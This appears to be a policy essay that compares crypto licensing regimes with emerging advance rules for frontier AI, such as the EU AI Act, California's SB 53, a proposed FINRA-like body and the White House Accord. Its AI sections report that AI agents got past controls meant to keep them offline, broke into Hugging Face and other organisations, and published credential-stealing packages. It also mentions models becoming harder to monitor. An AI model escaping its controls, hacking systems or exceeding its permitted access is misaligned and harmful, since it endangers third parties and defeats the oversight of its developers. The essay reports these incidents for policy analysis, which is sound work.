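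Binance, the largest company without a licence, applied in Greece after speculation that it would choose Malta or Latvia (Roberts, 2026, in Fortune). In mid-June, *Exclusive-Binance set to lose permission to operate in EU, sources say* (Papadimas, O'Donnell and Howcroft) reported that Greece was about to reject the application. Binance said it had worked with regulators for 18 months and understood that the Greek authority considered its application compliant. It then withdrew the application and began winding down its EU services.

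Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa, in *Exclusive-Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*, cite unnamed sources who said officials worried about Binance's past penalties for money laundering, its complicated structure and its appetite for risk. One source pointed to the influence of Changpeng Zhao, who had said in February that he was still the ultimate owner. Gillian Lynch, who runs Binance's European business, replied that Zhao was "100% removed" from the company and that Binance did not know why it had failed.

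Her complaint resembles Coinbase's about the SEC. Companies cannot learn from a published list of requirements exactly how a regulator will judge their reputation, and because Binance withdrew, other applicants have no formal decision to learn from. But MiCA reversed the burden that had slowed American agencies. The CFTC and the SEC had to go to court while Binance stayed open, whereas European regulators could decline to license it. Paech recommends making market access conditional in this way so that governments keep leverage over companies based elsewhere.

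The EU may find it harder to keep Binance out than to refuse it a licence. MiCA lets a foreign exchange serve a European who approaches it entirely on their own initiative. ESMA reads this exception narrowly, but an exchange that wanted European customers could abuse it, much as BitMEX and Binance let Americans through their location blocks.

The public register of licensed companies is also basic. National regulators email updates to ESMA, which publishes them as spreadsheets, so a company that has lost its licence could still appear on the list, according to iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (2026). ESMA plans to replace the system in mid-2027. At the start of December 2026, the register still did not include Binance or Bitget, another large exchange.

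### Malta and the choice of regulator

Because of the passport, every EU country depends on how carefully the others license companies. Malta had courted crypto companies since 2017 and licensed several large exchanges within weeks of MiCA's start. In April 2025 ESMA began reviewing how the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, had licensed one company, which ESMA did not name.

The results came out on 10 July. ESMA found that the MFSA fully met expectations for staff and expertise, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for licensing. According to BusinessNow.mt, the MFSA had approved the company despite unresolved problems, including problems with conflicts of interest, computer security and controls against money laundering. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers found it "unclear" why the MFSA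 had not made the company fix its main deficiencies before approving it.

Malta's defenders can reasonably point to how few firms it licensed. Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that more than 180 companies had registered in Malta before it introduced its own licences, and only 13 obtained one. A regulator eager to please the industry would presumably have approved more. The MFSA also promised to carry out ESMA's recommendations by the end of September 2025. The review covered a single licence, so it shows that one approval came too early but not that Malta was generally lax.

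Other countries were still concerned. In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, and France warned that it might try to stop some companies licensed elsewhere in the EU from operating in France. The European Commission went further in December, proposing that ESMA supervise all licensed crypto companies. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments, and Malta opposed it.

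With a single supervisor, companies could no longer seek a license in the most lenient country. In a 2024 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The SEC Can Learn a Thing or Two from Europe*, the legal scholar Alexandros Kazimirov had already warned that 27 national enforcers would interpret MiCA differently and invite arbitrage. But ESMA would have to build up expertise that some national regulators already have, and if it misjudged a company, the mistake would apply across the whole EU.

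The Binance case suggests that closer cooperation between regulators can solve part of the problem. Binance contacted four or five regulators, and one source told Howcroft and colleagues that officials in Greece, Ireland and Latvia coordinated closely to treat it consistently. But regulators still compete for business. In July 2026 Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, told Reuters that other EU regulators, which he did not name, had "invited us to apply".

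### Tether's stablecoin

MiCA's rules are stricter for stablecoins than for other tokens. They treat a token tied to a single currency as electronic money, which only an authorised bank or e-money company may issue. The issuer must redeem the token at face value on demand and keep at least 30 per cent of its reserves in bank deposits, or 60 per cent if the token is especially large.

Tether, the issuer of USDT, did not apply. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, argued that large bank deposits would make a stablecoin less safe, because deposit insurance would cover only a small part of the money if a bank failed. Circle, Tether's main rival, had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank collapsed in March 2023, and its USDC token briefly fell below 90 cents. Circle still accepted the European rules and obtained a French licence in July 2024.

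Tether's history is a strong argument for checking reserves in advance. In 2021 the CFTC fined it $41 million for claiming that dollars fully backed USDT. The agency found that Tether had held enough money on only 27.6 per cent of the days in a 26-month period between 2016 and 2018. A rush to redeem during that period could have left holders unpaid, but the fine came three years after it ended.

Europeans lost easy access to USDT when exchanges withdrew it in early 2025. The only benefit to them so far has been protection against a failure that hasn't happened.

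### New York's BitLicense

New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, introduced the BitLicense in June 2015, after a year of public consultation that drew thousands of comments. Any company that holds or exchanges crypto for New Yorkers needs one, unless it obtains a trust charter, which is similar to a limited banking licence.

Applicants pay a $5,000 fee, and their managers undergo fingerprinting and background checks. A licensed company must hold the same type and amount of crypto that it owes its customers, and it may not lend those assets. It needs a cybersecurity programme and controls against money laundering, and must ask the department before launching a materially new product. The department sets each company's capital requirement individually.

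At least ten companies stopped serving New York that summer rather than apply, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. Kraken said the cost would exceed the value of its New York business. Bitstamp, an exchange that did apply, said its application cost roughly $100,000, mostly for lawyers and staff time. Coinbase did not receive its licence until January 2017, and after five years the department had approved only about 25 companies. New Yorkers therefore had fewer exchanges and tokens to choose from than other Americans.

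New Yorkers' narrow choice of licensed crypto firms helped them in 2022. When FTX's American exchange went bankrupt, customers in other states lost access to their accounts, but New Yorkers were spared because the exchange had no licence there and did not accept the state's residents. Other companies ignored the rules. According to the state's attorney general, more than 26,000 New Yorkers had money in Celsius, an unlicensed crypto lender that froze withdrawals in June 2022.

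Licensed companies also let customers down. Gemini, an exchange with a New York trust charter, ran a programme called Earn through which customers lent their crypto to Genesis Global Capital for interest. Genesis froze withdrawals days after FTX failed, affecting 230,000 people, including at least 29,000 New Yorkers. The rule against lending out customers' assets did not help, because these customers had agreed to the loans. The department later fined Gemini $37 million for failing to check Genesis properly, and customers got their coins back in 2024, after about 18 months. They did better than FTX's customers, who were repaid in dollars at 2022 prices, but largely because of a settlement in Genesis's bankruptcy.

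A state licence also gave no protection against federal agencies. In 2016 the department licensed a Ripple subsidiary to sell XRP, and four years later the SEC sued Ripple over its XRP sales. Coinbase had held a BitLicense for more than six years when the SEC sued it. Advance rules give companies certainty only if the other regulators with authority over those companies accept the result.

### The GENIUS Act

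Congress took the licensing approach to stablecoins in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The Act allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They must back every dollar of tokens with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similarly safe assets. Each month they must publish a report of what the reserves contain, which an accounting firm examines and the chief executive certifies. If an issuer fails, its token holders have first claim on the reserves.

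An issuer with no more than $10 billion of tokens can choose a state regulator if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. Larger issuers, whose failure would do the most damage, generally need a federal supervisor. Regulators have 120 days to decide on a complete application, and if they miss the deadline, the application is automatically approved. This protects companies from being left without an answer, as Coinbase was at the SEC, but it could also push an understaffed regulator into approving an issuer it has not finished examining.

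The Act left much of the detail to agencies and gave them a year to write it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed rules for applications in December 2025, and the main regulator of national banks proposed broader rules in February 2026. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027, so there is almost no evidence yet of how well it works. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop offering Americans stablecoins from unapproved issuers.

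The Act has already influenced Tether. Foreign issuers can keep selling to Americans if the Treasury accepts their home country's rules and they meet other conditions, but some of Tether's reserves, such as gold and bitcoin, would not qualify. In September 2025 Tether announced a separate token for the American market, USAT, with a federally chartered bank as its issuer. Tether had refused to change its product for Europe, but the American market matters more to it, and the Act lets issuers keep their reserves in Treasury bills, which Tether already held in large amounts.

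### Licensing compared with lawsuits

Licensing gave companies clearer instructions than enforcement did. MiCA specified how much capital a European exchange needed and what it had to do with customers' cash, while American exchanges had to infer their duties from enforcement complaints that named different tokens. The remaining uncertainty in Europe was mostly about how a regulator would judge a particular company.

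Advance rules spread their cost across the whole industry, whereas lawsuits concentrate it on a few companies. Ripple's chief executive said it had spent more than $150 million defending itself, about 1,500 times what Bitstamp spent on its BitLicense application. But every applicant in New York had to pay, including companies that no agency would have sued. Taxpayers or licence holders also fund the supervisors. The MFSA grew from 230 staff in 2018 to 550 in 2025, though only some of them work on crypto.

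Small companies probably suffer most from these fixed costs, and Kazimirov argues that MiCA favours established financial institutions. The drop from 3,000 registered companies to 244 licensed ones fits that view. It would also fit if many of the registered companies were weak or inactive, in which case the drop would be a benefit. Lawsuits discourage entry too, but nobody can count the companies that stayed out because they feared the SEC.

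Japan provides the clearest evidence on customers' losses, because FTX failed under different rules there than elsewhere. Japan began licensing exchanges in 2017, three years after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was once the largest in the world. Exchanges there must keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX's Japanese subsidiary followed that rule, and its customers could withdraw their coins from February 2023, three months after the bankruptcy. Customers of the main exchange waited much longer and received dollars. However, the subsidiary was small, and FTX had bought it only months before the collapse, so Bankman-Fried had little time to interfere with it. Japan's regulator also ordered the subsidiary to keep its assets in the country as soon as FTX got into trouble.

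Japanese licensing was less successful at preventing theft. Hackers took about $530 million from the exchange Coincheck in January 2018, while its licence application was still pending, and about $300 million from a licensed exchange, DMM Bitcoin, in 2024. Both exchanges compensated their customers.

The European evidence on losses is much weaker. MiCA's rules for exchanges began more than two years after FTX failed, so they were not in force during the crash that did most of the damage in the United States. Lawmakers could also learn from the crash, since the EU did not formally adopt the law until 2023. Europe's market differs from America's in size and in the companies that serve it, and many Europeans traded on the same offshore exchanges as customers elsewhere. New York's results are hard to separate from the effects of federal enforcement, which applied there too, and companies willing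 to go through its application process may have been more careful to begin with. The first failure of a large exchange with a MiCA licence would be a better test, because it would show whether customers' assets were where the law required them to be.

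## Advance rules for frontier AI

A crypto exchange needs a licence to open in the European Union, but a developer can release a frontier model there, or in the United States, without anyone's permission. Existing advance rules mostly require large developers to examine their models, publish how they deal with the risks, and tell officials when something goes wrong. These rules are closer to MiCA's white paper requirements than to its licensing requirements. China is stricter. Since 2023, it has required companies to register many chatbots with the government before offering them to the public.

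The main regimes in Europe and the United States, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
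| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
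| Federal testing framework | Developers that volunteer | Let the government test new models' hacking skills | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

### The EU AI Act's duties for models

The AI Act began as a law about AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as the legal research institute LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The duties in that chapter have applied since August 2025.

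The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", a danger that could spread across the EU. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

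The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved, fills in much of the detail. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, or find their own way to comply, as Meta has chosen.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

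The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler found the office cooperative before August and more demanding afterwards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

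### When is a hacking incident "serious"?

The Act's first hard case was the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved and 700 of them joined the attack, after getting past controls meant to keep them off the internet. It is hard to tell from the Act whether a developer has to report such an incident, though it seems obvious that it should.

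The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote that definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no serious incident to report, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, nobody was hurt, and "property" appears to mean physical objects.

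In guidelines published in July 2025, a year before the break-in came to light, the Commission said that serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the broad reading persuasive because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see.

It was also unclear whether the Act applied to the incident, because it mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the attack was not meant for release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If only the unreleased model had taken part, the duty to report would have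 been much more doubtful.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a shared software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. That can be true even if OpenAI also filed a report, since the blog post may have come first.

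The AI Office then asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It also notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

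The term "serious incident" is causing the same kind of trouble as "investment contract" did in crypto. In both cases, officials have applied a phrase to a product that the phrase's drafters did not have in mind. But the Commission published its broad reading before the incident, while exchanges learned from the SEC's complaints against Binance and Coinbase which tokens it considered securities.

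### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and let the state sue them for damages if they failed. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report on the model and their assessments of its risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

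Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office. LawAI identifies four kinds of incident in the law, three of which require physical harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is a catastrophic risk that has caused harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, though developers may find it hard to judge whether an incident meets that test. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company will often fall outside all four.

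LawAI points out that a report can also contain very little. The developer only has to describe the incident briefly and say when it happened, why it qualifies as reportable and whether the model was in use inside the company. The emergency office has no specific power to demand a technical investigation or a second report. It can share what it learns with the federal government but not with other developers who may have the same weakness.

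Newsom has since ordered state officials to recommend changes. LawAI wants developers to report certain events whether or not anyone is hurt, including the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack carried out by a model on its own. It also wants the state to be able to add categories by regulation and to compel records and testimony. These are sensible fixes because observers can usually tell whether a model broke out of its test environment, but they can reasonably disagree about whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased.

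New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The amended Act drops that ban but keeps the duties to publish and report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department, which runs the BitLicense, can refuse a crypto company a licence, but the new office will have no similar power over AI developers.

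### Washington's unpublished tests

The federal government has chosen voluntary testing, under the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The administration finished the details by its 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests assess a model's hacking skills, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official who announced the tests would not immediately say how the government would measure those skills or report the results.

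The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skill could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish what happens to a model that does badly. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the order against it arrived, so taking part in voluntary tests evidently doesn't protect a developer from an unexpected order.

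### A FINRA for AI

The June order led industry and officials to look for a more orderly process, and many of them settled on the same model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the SEC supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a similar Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. Under the plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both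 praised the plan, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the plan was with the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in mid-July. It was meant to please both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised decisions. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test, and what part the SEC would play given that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held. David Sacks disliked the general direction and said America was "tying itself in knots," partly by pushing for government approval of models.

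#### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA can write rules, inspect firms, fine them and expel them. Federal law requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so expulsion usually ends a broker's business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A private AI body with the same structure but no law requiring membership would depend on the goodwill of the companies it tested. The voluntary stage of the Hassabis plan could begin immediately, but the compulsory stage would probably need an act of Congress.

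The SEC did not always supervise so closely, as *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably unused. Congress later extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association eventually became FINRA. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private regulators' rules and penalties.

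Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, issued a warning about the idea for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026. FINRA's history offers some support to critics like him. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who had coordinated their prices at investors' expense. The association had known of warning signs for years, but the dealers were among its most influential members.

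#### How to design one

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, two former government AI specialists, Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, and a digital policy scholar, Kat Duffy, think a body like FINRA could work, but that its early design will decide whether people trust it. They compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave generous ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though even public members can drift towards the industry's view.

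Some of their concerns have no parallel in finance. A test could reveal that a model can design a weapon, which would be a national security secret of a kind that inspecting a stockbroker does not produce. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Allied governments may not accept the judgement of an American body funded by American companies. There is also no settled way to measure what a frontier model can do, and a certificate may be out of date because the model has changed since it was tested.

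Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry should pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could fund shared testing tools, and a separate organisation would carry out the evaluations. This would stop developers from funding the standards they are judged by, but it depends on finding outside money, and the federal testing centre's small budget suggests that Congress hasn't been eager to provide it.

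#### The constitutional problem

Frazier, a legal scholar who wrote the analysis for the Cato Institute, accepts much of the case for using private experts, including that the government lacks expertise and that its procedures are slow (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). But Congress generally cannot give a private group coercive power without supervising how it is used. Public officials must keep the final say, and the more a private regulator can do to an unwilling company, the more supervision it needs.

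In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would have comparable power over a developer. If the government reviewed each decision closely enough to satisfy the courts, the process might lose the speed that made a private body attractive.

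Frazier would therefore divide the testing of models among several specialised private bodies, each overseen by the agency that already knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. The federal testing centre would set a minimum standard for all of them. Private experts could update tests as often as they liked, but a government agency would either make any decision to fine a company or stop a release, or promptly review it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews in the statute.

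That division of powers is well thought out, but the division of subjects could recreate a problem from crypto. A single frontier model can write an attack program and explain how to grow a virus, so it might need several reviews. A danger such as deception, which no existing agency covers, could be left out, as crypto's spot market was. Frazier recognises that companies might shop for the most lenient tester, and relies on the common minimum standard to limit the damage.

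By early December the administration had created neither the Hassabis body nor the Treasury's. It had instead asked the companies to look after themselves.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It came after several of them had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

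- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor that checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

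The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

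Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits themselves have no set date. The companies will also hire the auditors and work out common standards among themselves. In effect, the Accord adopts the industry's half of the FINRA model without a supervisor like the SEC. This is still better than having no outside check, particularly if the auditors publish their findings, which the Accord doesn't require.

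On 24 September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a stricter alternative, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could therefore bring a penalty of about $91 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September, the same day the companies signed the Accord.

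### Regulating models or companies

A statute has to say whom it covers, and both the EU and California start from the computing used to train a model. A common rule of thumb gives

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data.

For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

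Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years. It would fall well below California's threshold and be no less dangerous. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold meant for a few leading models also comes to cover many that are no longer near the frontier.

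*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an early example. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved by using more computing power on each question and devoting more of its training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

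Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute another model used to generate the training data, or the compute used in a failed run that the developer had to restart. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a smaller model, should the law cover the smaller one? A legislature could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer whichever answers kept them under the limit.

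An alternative is to cover models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to recognise such abilities, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. Coinbase had a similar problem when the SEC used its token questionnaire as evidence that the company knew the law.

One proposal is to regulate large developers as companies. Its sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The company would answer for its activities as a whole, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses models internally. A regulator could ask for regular reports on new abilities and dangers without first deciding what counts as a new model.

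The crypto record supports this argument. A regulator could not have learned from the tokens on FTX that Alameda was borrowing customers' deposits, because the danger was in how the company was run. The Hugging Face incident also supports it. The model mainly responsible was internal, and LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether its training passed 10²⁶ operations. LawAI therefore wants California to apply the reporting duty to the developer, whichever of its models is involved.

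Companies could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Their answer to the spread of dangerous abilities to smaller developers is weaker. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law about companies that spend $1 billion would not cover it. They concede this and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure while keeping special rules for the largest developers.

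California already has a partial version of their idea, because its fullest duties depend on revenue as well as compute. Revenue is a worse measure than spending, though, because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing could train a leading model without facing those duties.

### The case against writing rules now

Nobody knows which dangers from frontier AI will matter most, so a legislature that writes detailed rules may require the wrong precautions. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident was out of date within two years of the Act becoming law. Even Council on Foreign Relations experts who favour a new regulator say there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. A premature rule can also be hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

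This is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to make a model safe, but a much weaker one against making them disclose what they know. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to help the public and the government understand the risks, and incident reports do that whichever risks prove important. Britain tried waiting, asking existing regulators to oversee uses of AI with a light touch and leaving the development of frontier models alone. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recommend that Britain now set up a regulator for the most advanced AI, with flexible principles instead of detailed rules.

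Rules may also protect the companies that can best afford to comply. Most of Europe's registered crypto companies did not get a MiCA licence, and the leaders of several large AI developers have praised the Hassabis plan. An established company might welcome a compulsory 30-day review that smaller rivals would find harder to manage, especially if the company helped fund the reviewer.

High thresholds deal with much of this problem. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety framework, and a start-up below the threshold doesn't have to. Rules about how people use AI can be far more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required impact assessments for many decisions involving AI. It defined decisions so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who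 saw the advertisement.

Delay is a more serious objection to any approval system. A 30-day review would use up nearly half of the 64-day lead that Raschka measured over the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an understaffed reviewer might take longer. The review would also postpone the benefits of a safe model, including help in finding security flaws to repair.

Some of this delay is avoidable, because the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks. Approving a model automatically when the government misses a deadline, as the GENIUS Act does for applications, would be risky if the model might help someone build a weapon, but a law could require the government to ask a judge for more time. The delay should also be compared with what happens without a process, as when Anthropic had to withdraw two models with no deadline for restoring them.

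### Why advance rules still need enforcement

Written duties work only if someone checks compliance, but the EU and California both rely heavily on what developers say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing and test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith". Tether's false claims about its reserves illustrate the risk of relying on a company's own statements.

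The EU could fine a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue as much as $900 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the precaution in the earlier worked example cost. A company that cared only about the fine would pay it rather than take the precaution, so SB 53 depends on companies also fearing embarrassment and the evidence a violation might give to people suing them for other reasons.

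Vague duties can also bring back the uncertainty that advance rules are supposed to remove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and did not require those safeguards in this case. Because SB 53 lets developers write the rules they must follow, a prosecutor may have to ask a judge to decide what a company meant by its own document. Developers could respond by making their frameworks vaguer, which would reduce their legal risk but make the frameworks less useful to everyone else.

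The EU faces a similar choice over what makes a cybersecurity breach "serious". The Commission could fine a developer for failing to report one and let the EU's courts decide what the word means, perhaps years later. LawAI recommends that the AI Office first amend its guidelines to say that attacks by models count and to explain when near misses do. It also suggests more lenient treatment for developers that report all their incidents, since a company that expects a fine for every report will look for reasons not to report.

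Even a vague written duty gives companies more guidance than the SEC gave crypto exchanges. Developers know that the Commission enforces the EU's rules for models, and they can read its guidelines and ask it to change them before anyone is fined. Older laws are still available where the written rules have gaps. LawAI also urges American prosecutors to test whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, covers developers whose AI agents break into other people's systems. Courts would have to decide whose intent matters when no person chose the target. LawAI wants Congress to amend the law to clearly cover developers who recklessly let this happen, but it does not think prosecutors should wait for the amendment.
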